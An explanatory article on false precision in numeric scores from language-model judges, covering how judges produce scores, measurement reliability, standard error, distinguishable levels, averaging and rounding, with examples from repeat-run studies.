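# False precision in numeric scores from language model raters

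## How a language model assigns a score, and what its digits claim

Companies and researchers use language models to rate text. A model may grade another model's answers, a student's essay, a conference paper or a research proposal, and it usually gives the grade as a number, such as 7.4 out of 10 or 86 out of 100. A language model used this way is called a judge. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, and their scores are now common on leaderboards and in research papers. These scores may have more digits than the measurement supports, a problem scientists call false precision.

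Suppose a language model judge reads two summaries of the same news article and gives the first 8.4 out of 10 and the second 8.6. The second summary may be better, but the judge could also reverse the scores on a second run, or it could be unable to tell the summaries apart and have printed different decimals by chance. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so it helps to look at how the model produces them.

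### From the prompt to the number

The prompt tells the judge what to rate, by which criteria and on what scale. A template in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge to reason step by step, then rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with an integer from 1 to 10. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The first scale has 10 possible values and the second has 101. This count is the scale's granularity, and whoever writes the prompt can change it by changing the range.

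Many prompts also carry a rubric, a written guide to scoring. Some rubrics only name the criteria, while others include level descriptions, which state what a given score means. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric with ten level descriptions. An 8 is for a very good response that may lack only slight refinements, and a 9 is for one whose remaining flaws are negligible. It would take a careful reader to tell those two apart. In *VoirDire* (2026), a prompt for scoring conference papers describes only some of the levels from 1 to 10 and lets the judge use 2, 4, 7 or 9 for papers that fall between two descriptions, but neither rubric defines a fractional score such as 8.4.

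The scale exists only as wording in the prompt, and that wording can contain mistakes. For example, the ten-level prompt that Girrbach and colleagues print still has an instruction to give an integer between 1 and 5 a few lines above its rubric, presumably left over from their five-level version.

After reading the prompt, a language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Where the score belongs, the model might put 60% on "8", 40% on "9" and almost nothing on any other token. The choice depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, here "8". At temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same text gets an 8 in about six runs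 out of ten and a 9 in the other four.

Even at temperature 0, a model running on a provider's servers may not give the same score every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists the batching of requests, the reduced numerical precision of the stored model, and small rounding differences in the arithmetic as possible causes. Any of these can slightly change the probabilities, which is enough to change the score when two scores are almost equally likely.

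The software picks the digits after a decimal point as it picks any other token. The number 8.4 typically takes three tokens, an "8", a point and a "4". A kitchen scale needs a better sensor to give another meaningful digit, but a judge can print 8.41 or 8.4127 simply because the prompt asked for it, using one or two more tokens. The extra digits may still reflect something about the text being scored, since the model computes their probabilities after reading it, but their presence isn't evidence that they do.

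Written reasoning complicates this. When the prompt asks for reasoning before the score, the model computes the score's probabilities after reading its own argument, and an argument that has already reached a conclusion may leave almost all the probability on one number. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for rating image and video captions, expresses the dependence as a formula:

p(i) = Σⱼ p(i | Rⱼ) × p(Rⱼ)

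Here i is a score and each Rⱼ is a piece of reasoning the model might have written. The probability of a score is the average of its probabilities after each possible piece of reasoning, weighted by how likely the model was to write that piece. Suppose the model is equally likely to write reasoning that leads firmly to a 7 or firmly to a 9. The mean score is 8, but a single run would put nearly all the probability on one of those scores and give no sign of the other. One run can replace the full average only if the expected score hardly changes from one piece of reasoning to the next, which is the condition *G-VEval* sets for using this shortcut.

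Software can also use all the probabilities at once instead of picking one token. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed this partly because judges tended to return whole numbers, and hence many ties, even when the prompt asked for decimals. They multiply each score s by its probability and add up the results:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the model puts 60% of its probability on 8 and 40% on 9, the weighted average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4. Swapping the percentages gives 8.6. So the two summaries' scores might differ only because the model splits its probability differently between 8 and 9. If the model instead drew one whole number for each summary at temperature 1, the second summary would score higher in 36% of cases, the first would score higher in 16%, and they would tie in 48%.

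Alignment researchers use the same calculation. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rates responses from 0 to 100 on how well they adhere to human values, helpfulness and safety. If it assigns a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, the response gets a score of 34, even though the model assigned no probability to 34.

The method needs the probabilities, which providers don't always disclose. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had to estimate GPT-4's by drawing 20 scores at temperature 1. The mean of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, so the second decimal of such an estimate can only be 0 or 5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) deals with a commercial interface that gives probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, far fewer than the 101 values of a 0–100 scale.

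A related method drops the rating scale. Girrbach and colleagues ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Both scores can be printed to any number of decimal places, even though the question has only two possible answers.

### Rating one text or comparing two

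A pointwise score is a number given to one text on its own. A judge can also read two texts together and choose the better one, which gives a pairwise verdict. Yagubyan treats both as outputs of one random process. Its inputs are the question, the texts, the wording of the prompt and the judge's settings, and its output is either a number from 1 to 10 or one of "A", "B" and "tie". On this definition, a score depends on the whole set-up, so an 8.4 from a different prompt or model is a different measurement.

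Ties arise differently in pairwise and pointwise scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lets the judge declare a tie when comparing two answers. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also offers a tie, but tells the judge to use it only for responses that are truly indistinguishable. In pointwise scoring, two texts tie when they get the same number, which is hard to avoid on a scale with few values.

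Zheng and colleagues saw drawbacks in both formats. Pointwise scoring may miss subtle differences between two texts, and its scores may change when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of texts grows, because n texts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 texts and 4,950 for 100. The order in which the judge sees the texts can also change its verdict, so they ask for each verdict twice, with the texts swapped, and count a win only if the same text wins both times. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) include a hybrid in which the judge sees both texts and scores each of them, and they average over the two orders.

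Anyone can turn two pointwise scores into a verdict by checking which is higher, but the verdict alone isn't enough to recover the scores. If a judge picks the second summary, that summary could have deserved an 8.6 or a 4. A judge that can't declare a tie must also pick a winner between two texts it would score the same.

### What a digit promises

The international vocabulary of measurement (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value. Repeatability is the closeness of repeated readings of the same thing, taken with the same procedure and instrument within a short time. Resolution is the smallest change in the thing measured that perceptibly changes the reading.

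If a kitchen scale shows 1,031, 1,029 and 1,030 g in three weighings of a bag holding exactly 1,000 g of flour, its repeatability is good but its accuracy is poor, because the readings agree to within 2 g but are all about 30 g too high. The consistent 30 g offset is a systematic error, and the scatter around it is random error. Averaging more weighings reduces the random error but not the systematic error. The scale's resolution may also be coarser than its display's. The display may count in single grams even though friction in the mechanism prevents a 2 g pinch of salt from changing the reading. JCGM has separate entries for the resolution of an instrument and that of its display.

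The scale in the prompt sets the granularity of a language model judge's scores, but the number of quality levels the judge can reliably tell apart depends on the judge. A judge scoring from 0 to 100 might distinguish only five levels. A judge can also be consistent but wrong, giving a text 8.43 on every run when the text deserves a 7.

The score a text deserves is itself loosely defined. JCGM notes that because definitions always leave out some detail, a quantity can have a set of true values consistent with its definition. That set is tiny for the weight of a bag of flour, but if a rubric separates "very good" from "excellent" by only a few adjectives, 8.4 and 8.6 could both be true values for the quality of the same summary.

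By the convention of significant figures, a writer prints only the digits that the measurement supports, though the last may be somewhat uncertain. A bare 8.4 therefore reads as "about 8.4, and probably not 8.6", and a bare 8.43 implies roughly ten times the precision. Laboratories that know their uncertainty follow a more exact rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), tells them to round the uncertainty to two significant figures and then the result to the same decimal place. A correction of 1.3578 mg with an uncertainty of 0.5775 mg becomes 1.36 ± 0.58 mg. By that rule, a judge's 8.43 with an uncertainty of, say, 1.2 would become 8.4 ± 1.2. The stated uncertainty shows readers how little the tenths digit means, which they couldn't tell from the score alone.

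### One score, a mean and a rank

The figure 8.4 can also be the mean of many scores, and there the decimal has another origin. Say a judge rates five texts by the same model and gives them 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9:

(8 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 5 = 8.4

The judge used only whole numbers, but the .4 in the mean shows that two texts in five got the higher score. Zheng and colleagues reported such means for MT-bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. Each model's figure is the mean of 160 scores out of 10, for example 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. If all the scores are whole numbers, the mean moves in steps of 1/160, or about 0.006, so the arithmetic justifies two decimals. But whether a gap of 0.1 between two models would hold on a new set of questions depends on how widely the scores vary.

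A mean of 7.94 describes a set of answers as a whole and does not justify reporting 7.94 for any one of them. Averaging also treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which a rubric written in words cannot guarantee. If the judge scores every answer half a point too high, the mean is also half a point too high.

A rank keeps the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them. Texts that score 8.6, 8.4 and 5.1 rank first, second and third, and the ranks don't show that the first two are almost level while the third is far behind. Placing the 8.6 above the 8.4 depends entirely on the tenths, even though ranks seem less precise because they are whole numbers. Ranks are more robust than scores in one respect, because a judge that scores every text a full point too low still puts them in the right order. Averaging ranks can also produce decimals. For example,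 a proposal that three judges rank second, second and third has a mean rank of 2.3.

### Fine scores or a few levels

Researchers disagree about how fine a judge's scores should be, and some argue that coarse scores throw away information the judge has already produced. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that if software keeps only the most probable score, many different distributions produce the same number. A text with 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 gets an 8, and so does a text with 60% on 8 and 40% on 7, although their weighted means are 8.4 and 7.6. Wang and colleagues grant that whole-number scores are easier to interpret, but object that they often tie and fail to capture slight preferences. Girrbach and colleagues are concerned with programs that generate several answers and keep the best one, since such a program has little basis for choosing when four answers tie at 9. *Auditing the Judge* applies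 the argument even to yes/no verdicts, which it describes as a one-bit degradation of a continuous probability.

The other view is that judges should use only a few levels, or answer yes or no. A person can write down what separates a pass from a fail, or each level of a four-level scale from the next, and then check whether two judges apply the description in the same way, but nobody can do that for a hundred levels. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, lists finer label schemes among the things that lower agreement. If the difference between 8.4 and 8.6 is mostly noise, a scale too coarse to show it is less likely to mislead the reader.

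The 40% probability that a model puts on 9 might reflect a text that falls just short of excellent, or it might equally reflect a tendency to print 9s whatever the text. *TrustJudge* proves that taking only the most probable score discards information about the model's output, but not that the discarded information is about the text. Only a comparison with an outside standard, such as the order in which good human raters rank the same texts, can show that it is.

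The argument from agreement is also incomplete, because finer scores can still put better texts higher on average even when raters agree on them less often. When agreement is measured by counting exact matches, raters with ten labels will agree less often than equally good raters with two, because they have more ways to differ. Judges who give the same text an 8 and a 9 disagree on a ten-point scale but agree that the text passes.

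## Calculating how many digits a score can bear

Anyone who has measured how much a judge's scores vary for reasons other than the quality of the text can calculate whether the gap between an 8.4 and an 8.6 is mostly noise. The formulas are much older than language models. Psychologists, doctors and factory engineers use them for exams, questionnaires and gauges, and the same formulas work for a judge.

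### Real quality, steady error and random error

The theory starts with a sum:

score = real quality + steady error + random error

or, in symbols, X = T + B + E. As with the kitchen scale, the steady error is the same on every run and the random error changes.

A judge's severity is its steady tendency to score every text lower or higher than a reference by the same amount. It cancels out when a reader compares two texts scored by the same judge. Steady errors that differ between texts do not cancel. For example, a judge that favours long sentences will overrate the same texts on every run.

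To describe how widely scores differ, statisticians use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is in the units of the scale. Variances are convenient because they add up when the contributions are unrelated. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between texts:

R = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

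*Reliability of Measurements Performed by Community-Drawn Anthropometrists from Rural Ethiopia* uses the same ratio, R, for body measurements of children. R ranges from 0, when all the differences between scores are noise, to 1, when they are all real. A rater's severity doesn't affect R, because adding half a point to every score doesn't change their spread.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in one score. de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, calculate it from the spread of the scores and their reliability:

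SEM = SD × √(1 − R)

A judge whose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.84 has a standard error of measurement of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 0.6 points.

The SEM is usually more informative than the reliability, because reliability depends on which texts the judge scored. In this example, the real differences between texts have an SD of about 1.4 points. If the same judge scored a set of texts that were all fairly good, with a real SD of only 0.6, its reliability would drop to 0.5 even though its errors were no larger.

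### The smallest difference that exceeds noise

When a reader compares two scores, both contain error. Bland, in *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?*, derives the consequence in two steps. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two error variances, so the typical error of the difference is √2 × SEM. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, 95% of differences between two measurements of the same thing fall within 1.96 times that amount:

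smallest difference = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 2.77 × SEM

With a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 0.6, two scores must differ by about 1.7 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Two texts of equal quality will often get scores a full point apart, and a gap of 0.2 is well within measurement error.

Even when the gap is below the limit, the text that scored 8.6 is slightly more likely to be the better one. If the reader knows nothing else about the two texts, the chance is about 59%. That might be enough for a program that has to pick one of two answers when a wrong pick does little harm, but it isn't enough for telling an author that one proposal is better than another.

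The 95% also applies to only one pair at a time. Ten equally good texts make 45 pairs, and on average about two will differ by more than the limit by chance. A reader who looks for the biggest gap in a ranking will tend to find one of these chance differences.

de Vet and colleagues add that a detectable difference isn't necessarily an important one. In medicine, patients or clinicians decide what change in a health score matters, and the SEM only determines whether the questionnaire can detect it. Likewise, someone has to decide whether 1.7 points of summary quality is a lot or a little.

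### Counting distinguishable levels

The SEM also determines how many quality levels a judge can tell apart. The first step is the separation G, which is the real spread divided by the error:

G = SD of real quality / SEM

*Number of Person or Item Strata* quotes the definition that Wright and Masters gave in their book *Rating Scale Analysis* (1982). Levels are distinct if their centres lie three errors apart, which is slightly more than the 2.77 needed for a difference to exceed noise. The number of levels is then:

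levels = (4G + 1) / 3

The formula follows from fitting such levels into the range of real quality. About 95% of texts lie within two SDs of the mean, so the range is four SDs wide, or 4G errors. The centres of the top and bottom levels are one error inside the ends of the range, so they are 4G − 2 errors apart. Dividing this distance by three gives the number of gaps between levels, and adding one gives the number of levels.

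Separation and reliability contain the same information, since R = G² / (1 + G²). Reliabilities that sound high correspond to surprisingly few levels:

| Reliability | Separation G | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 13.6 |

The judge with a reliability of 0.84 can distinguish 3.4 levels. A judge would need a reliability of 0.98 to distinguish all ten levels of a ten-point scale, and about 0.9998 to distinguish 100 levels.

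The formula gives a fairly generous count because it treats the best and worst texts as real extremes. *Number of Person or Item Strata* recommends using G itself as the count when the extreme scores could be accidents, and notes that Wright preferred this in the classroom. A fractional result such as 3.4 is best read as "three, perhaps four".

Factories use a similar measure to decide whether a gauge is good enough. SigmaZone, which publishes statistical software, calculates the number of distinct categories as 1.41 times the spread of the parts divided by the spread of the measuring error, rounded down. A gauge needs at least five categories to pass, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.93. The judge above has three and would fail. Minitab's *What is the number of distinct categories?* gives the example of a scale that reads in 5 g steps, which is fine for weighing out 4,000 g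 of one chemical but useless for 2 g of another. Similarly, a judge can be precise enough to separate rough drafts from finished essays but not to rank the finished ones.

### What counts as error: an example with essays

The formulas require a decision about which variation is real and which is error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides the data for a worked example. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese-language student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000, and Sunkavalli split the variance of the scores by source:

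| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | 14,552 |
| Judge | 4,048 |
| Judge × topic | 245 |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 |
| Repetition | 1,877 |

The first row is the variation between essays that the judges agree on. The "judge" row is the variation in severity, since some models score every essay lower than others do. "Judge × topic" and "judge × essay" are differences particular to a judge, such as one model's tendency to score a certain essay high, that persist when it scores the essay again. "Repetition" is the variation between runs of the same model on the same essay.

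The SEMs and levels in the next table are a new calculation from these components and not figures from the study.

| Situation | Error variance | SEM | Smallest difference | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge scores again | 1,877 | 43 | 120 | 4.0–4.5 |
| One judge scores every essay, and its individual opinions count as error | 5,593 | 75 | 207 | 2.5 |
| Each score may come from any judge | 9,641 | 98 | 272 | 2.0 |

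In the first row, only repetition counts as error. The SEM is √1,877, or 43 points, and measures only how far the score would move if the same model read the same essay again. The number of levels depends on which variance counts as real. If variance specific to the judge is included, the real variance is 14,552 + 245 + 3,471 = 18,268, so G is 3.1 and the judge can distinguish 4.5 levels. If only the shared variance of 14,552 counts, G is 2.8 and the judge can distinguish 4.0 levels.

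Most readers want to know about the essay rather than one model's opinion of it, so for them the judge's individual opinions count as errors, even when they are consistent, and the second row applies. The judge's severity still doesn't matter in that row, because it raises or lowers all the essays' scores together.

When a reader sees a bare "640" without knowing which model produced it, or compares it with a score from another model, all three kinds of error count. *The 22-item Positive Health questionnaire (PH22) is reliable and applicable* does the same for a hospital questionnaire by including systematic differences between rounds of measurement in the SEM. With an SEM of 98, two scores have to differ by about 270 points, more than a quarter of the scale, before the difference exceeds noise.

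The 1000-point scale looks far more precise than it is. The judge marks five criteria in steps of 40 points each, so the total can take only 26 values. Within that range, a reader can reliably distinguish between two and five levels.

These numbers depend on the setup. Sunkavalli ran the models at temperature 0.7, and a lower temperature would reduce the repetition error in the first row but leave most of the error in the other two. The sample covers eight topics, with essays chosen to span the range of human scores. The same judges would distinguish fewer levels among essays closer in quality.

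The calculation also counts any variation the judges share as real quality. If all twelve models overrate long essays, this bias goes into the 14,552 and raises the number of levels. The same would happen if they all missed the same factual mistake. Agreement among judges therefore sets an upper limit on how well they measure quality. A researcher needs a standard from outside the group of judges to find out how much of the shared variation reflects real quality.

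### Averages of many scores

Averages can bear more digits than single scores, because random errors partly cancel. If scores have a standard deviation of s and are independent of each other, the standard error of the mean of n scores is:

standard error = s / √n

MT-bench reports means of 160 scores to two decimals. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be 1.5 / √160, or about 0.12, so a mean of 7.94 could easily have been 7.8 or 8.1 with another set of similar questions. The first decimal is therefore uncertain, and the second gives almost no information. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, reducing it to 0.01 would take (1.5 / 0.01)² = 22,500 scores.

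If two models each answer a different set of 160 questions, the gap between their mean scores must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.12, or about 0.33 points, to be distinguished from chance. A smaller gap can be enough when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores and the researcher can average the per-question differences. If those differences have an SD of 1 point, for example, the gap must exceed only about 0.15 points.

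Rerunning the judge on the same answers is a weaker test than using new questions. *The Modified painDETECT Questionnaire for Patients with Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis* calculates the smallest detectable difference for a group of patients measured twice by dividing the smallest detectable difference for one patient by √n. For a judge with an SEM of 0.6 scoring 160 answers, the result is 0.13 points. A leaderboard score could stay within 0.13 points on every rerun and still change by 0.3 with new questions.

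The scores must also be independent. MT-bench questions come in two parts, and a model that misunderstands the first part will probably do badly on the second. If the two parts always got the same score, there would be only 80 independent results and the standard error would be 0.17.

Averaging doesn't reduce steady errors at all. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), has an example with ten 1,000-ohm resistors, each calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the ten resistors had independent errors, connecting them in series would give a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. But an error in the standard shifts all ten in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm. Similarly, when one judge scores every answer, its severity shifts the mean by the full amount, even over 22,500 scores.

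Averaging repeated runs on one text has the same limit because, as Sunkavalli notes, repetition makes a biased estimate more precise but leaves it biased. In the essay data, averaging ten runs of one judge reduces the repetition error from 43 points to 14. Someone who counted only that error would conclude that the judge could now distinguish 13 levels. If the judge's individual biases also count as error, the SEM falls only from 75 to 62, and the number of levels rises from 2.5 to 2.9. No number of runs can bring that SEM below 61.

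Averaging over different judges is more effective because their individual biases also partly cancel, but the error they all share remains.

### When noise helps

A scale with few values adds an error of its own. If a judge may only give whole numbers, an 8 could stand for any quality between 7.5 and 8.5. When every point in that interval is equally likely, the typical error is:

rounding error = step / √12 ≈ 0.29 × step

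Rounding to whole numbers on a ten-point scale introduces an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The figure is the same on a 0–100 scale, but each point covers a tenth as much of the scale.

Metrologists disagree about how to combine rounding error with the scatter of repeated readings, which already includes some of it. JCGM (2008) takes the square root of the sum of their squares. ISO 14253-2, an industrial standard, uses the larger of the two. For a scatter of 0.6 and a step of 1, the results are 0.67 and 0.60. Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008), in *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, compared the methods in simulations and found that the JCGM method works better on average, though it is approximate. The choice makes little difference for a noisy judge.

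Rounding matters more for a judge with no noise. Even if a deterministic judge gives a text an 8 on every run, JCGM (2008) points out that identical readings do not reduce the uncertainty to zero, because a range of true values would produce the same reading. If the text deserves an 8.4, the mean after a thousand runs is still 8.00.

If a judge is noisy, averaging its scores over many runs can recover a decimal that rounding removes from each score. Suppose each run adds a random error to an underlying score of 8.4 before rounding to a whole number. Some runs end up above 8.5 and become a 9, and the proportion of 9s depends on how close the underlying score is to 8.5. With bell-shaped noise, the long-run mean is 8.16 for an SD of 0.1, 8.31 for an SD of 0.2, and 8.40 for an SD of 0.5.

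Engineers call the deliberate use of this effect dithering. Potzick (1999), in *Noise averaging and measurement resolution*, mentions that sound engineers add noise to a recording before digitizing it, to make rounding errors less audible. He calculated that for measuring instruments without noise, the uncertainty from rounding (stated as twice the typical error) is 0.577 of a step, no matter how many readings the user averages. With random noise one step wide, it falls to 0.25 of a step after 10 readings, 0.08 after 100 and 0.025 after 1,000.

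Phillips and colleagues found that when the SD of the noise is below about half a step, the mean settles too close to the nearest step, as with the 8.16 and 8.31 above. Enough noise removes this steady error, but it also increases the number of runs needed to estimate the mean precisely. With an SD of 0.5, it takes about 130 runs to estimate the mean to within 0.1 point.

Dithering works in instruments because the noise is independent of the quantity measured and enters before rounding. A language model's noise is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, because the model may print some 9s regardless of the text. The calculation shows that averaging can recover finer detail, but whether it does so for a particular judge has to be tested.

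Averaging over many different texts reduces rounding error even when the judge is deterministic, because the errors partly cancel. A text that deserves an 8.4 loses 0.4 to rounding, while one that deserves a 7.7 gains 0.3. Over 160 texts of varied quality, the rounding error of the mean is about 0.29 / √160, or 0.02 points.

### Rounding the result without losing data

JCGM (2008) gives nearly the same rounding rule as NIST, with at most two significant digits for the uncertainty. It also recommends keeping the "±" sign for a wider interval, usually two standard uncertainties on each side, which covers about 95% of the plausible values. An essay score of 640 with an SEM of 75 would then be reported as 640 ± 150.

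If a judge's weighted average is 8.4271 and the SEM is 0.60, this rule allows 8.43, although the second decimal is tiny compared with the error. That does little harm if the uncertainty is printed next to the score. But most judge scores appear without their uncertainty, so readers can only infer precision from the number of digits.

For a bare score, the rounding formula is a more useful guide. If the printed step is as large as the SEM, rounding raises the total error by only 4%, since √(1 + 1/12) = 1.04. Finer steps can remove at most that 4%, but printing only the distinguishable levels, which are three SEMs apart, raises the error by 32%. The number of levels is therefore a poor guide to the number of values to print, because a difference too small to be reliable can still be slightly informative. For the judge with an SEM of 0.6, half points are about right, and 8.4271 becomes 8.5.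 For essay scores with an SEM of 75, even rounding to the nearest hundred raises the error only from 75 to 80.

Rounding permanently destroys information, which is a problem when the rounded numbers go into further calculations. Denker (2003), in *Uncertainty as Applied to Measurements and Calculations*, tells students to write enough digits to avoid unintended loss of information, and only then to keep the number of digits convenient. Rounding 7.449 to two decimals gives 7.45, rounding that to one gives 7.5, and rounding again gives 8, although 7.449 is closer to 7. If four texts score 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, their scores all round to 8, and nobody can later check whether their order agreed with that of human raters.

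But the objection applies to the stored data, not to the printed scores. NIST tells laboratories not to round intermediate values and to round only once they have the final uncertainty. JCGM (2008) likewise allows extra digits where later calculations need them, and suggests testing a detailed measurement report by asking whether someone could update the result if new information appeared. A research team can follow both by storing every score exactly as the judge gave it, along with the model version, prompt and temperature. The team would then calculate means and ranks from the stored scores and round only the numbers it prints. A table could show two proposals tied at 8.5 while the data file still has 8.43 and 8.61.

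## The same judge rating the same text again

The simplest way to measure a judge's random error is to give it the same text, prompt and settings many times and see how much the scores vary. This method misses errors that are the same on every run. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two small language models score each response three times from 0 to 100, therefore reports the share of identical repeats separately from agreement with human raters. Sunkavalli describes a similar statistic for essay scores as measuring "consistency, not correctness".

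### Fifty runs on each answer

Yagubyan repeated each rating 50 times, while most earlier studies used five repeats or fewer. The 29 questions covered ten kinds of task, including writing, coding, maths and ethics, and each had one answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both at temperature 1. For each question, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

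For the pairwise verdicts, Yagubyan calculated each question's flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. If one answer wins 43 of 50 comparisons, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The mean over both judges was 13.6%, but few questions were close to it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest rate was 56%, meaning that the most common verdict came up in only 44% of the runs, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Some flips may be due to answer order rather than chance, because Yagubyan randomised the order between runs.

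The pointwise scores don't have that problem. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which is the standard error of measurement if variation between runs is the only error counted. Yagubyan gives a 95% margin of ±1.2 points for one score, and the smallest difference between two scores that exceeds noise is again about 1.7 points. If one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9, each from a single run, that is therefore not good evidence that the second is better.

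Yagubyan also reports the intraclass correlation, which is the reliability R with repetition as the main source of error. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 55% of the variance was real and 45% was noise, which gives 1.8 distinguishable levels.

The figure is this low partly because of the choice of texts. Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers of similar quality, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. The variances imply that real quality had a standard deviation of only 0.67 points. If the same judges scored texts with a real standard deviation of 1.5 and made errors of the same size, their reliability would be 0.86 and they could distinguish 3.7 levels. The errors might be larger in the middle of the scale, though, because a score near 10 can't go much higher.

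*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using a coefficient that measures how consistently a rubric's yes/no items agree with each other. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for a set of verdicts with no scoring errors. A reader might blame the judge for this value, but the responses almost entirely determined it.

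On average, the mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan argues that pairwise comparison therefore exaggerates quality differences, since the judges often picked a clear winner between answers they scored almost the same. A significance test also found no difference between the two sets of answers, but it only checked whether one model's answers scored higher overall, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

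The mean of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.085, so chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 between equally good answers. The observed gaps are about two and four times as large. The judges therefore scored some answers consistently higher, by a fraction of a point too small to detect in a single score. A pairwise verdict may reflect the same small difference.

Yagubyan tested how many runs a stable verdict needs by drawing random samples from the 50 runs and comparing each sample's majority with the majority of all 50. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for about 90% agreement, and 11 for 95%. For the 15 questions with a flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

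The study is also small. It used two judges, both small, older models from one company, and one of them rated its own answers in every pair.

### Temperature, spread and order

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, measured how the scatter grows with temperature. Their judge rated 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a scale from −10 to +10. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the mean scores with the order the researchers intended when they generated the responses. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

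| Temperature | Mean standard deviation of repeated scores | Rank correlation with the intended order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

At temperature 1, a typical score is off by about a full point, so a decimal place in a single score would be meaningless. The scatter is uneven here too. At temperature 0.5, at least half of the responses got the same score in all five runs, so the average scatter of 0.59 comes entirely from the rest.

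The order survived because the responses were far apart. Ten were extremely sycophantic, ten neutral and ten extremely dismissive. In the study's main data, these groups had mean scores of 9.5, 6.0 and −9.2. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, scoring each response once would rank a 9.5 above a 6.0 about 99% of the time. If the underlying scores were half a point apart, it would rank the higher one first only 64% of the time. The steady correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that random error doesn't disturb a coarse ranking, but not whether a judge would rank similar texts the same way twice.

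In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables, 312 outputs in all, in each of three runs. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of the outputs and within 10 points of each other for 95%. But the rankings of a table's eight versions agreed poorly across runs, with a mean agreement of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top-scoring version, or group of tied versions, was the same in all three runs for only 16 tables. A program that kept the earliest of the top-scoring versions would have made the same choice in every run for 25 of the 39 tables.

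Lowering the temperature reduces how much repeated scores vary, but it doesn't improve the judge's estimate of quality. It can also make a score look certain when the model gave two numbers almost equal probability.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same score

When Yagubyan reran each comparison ten times at temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%.

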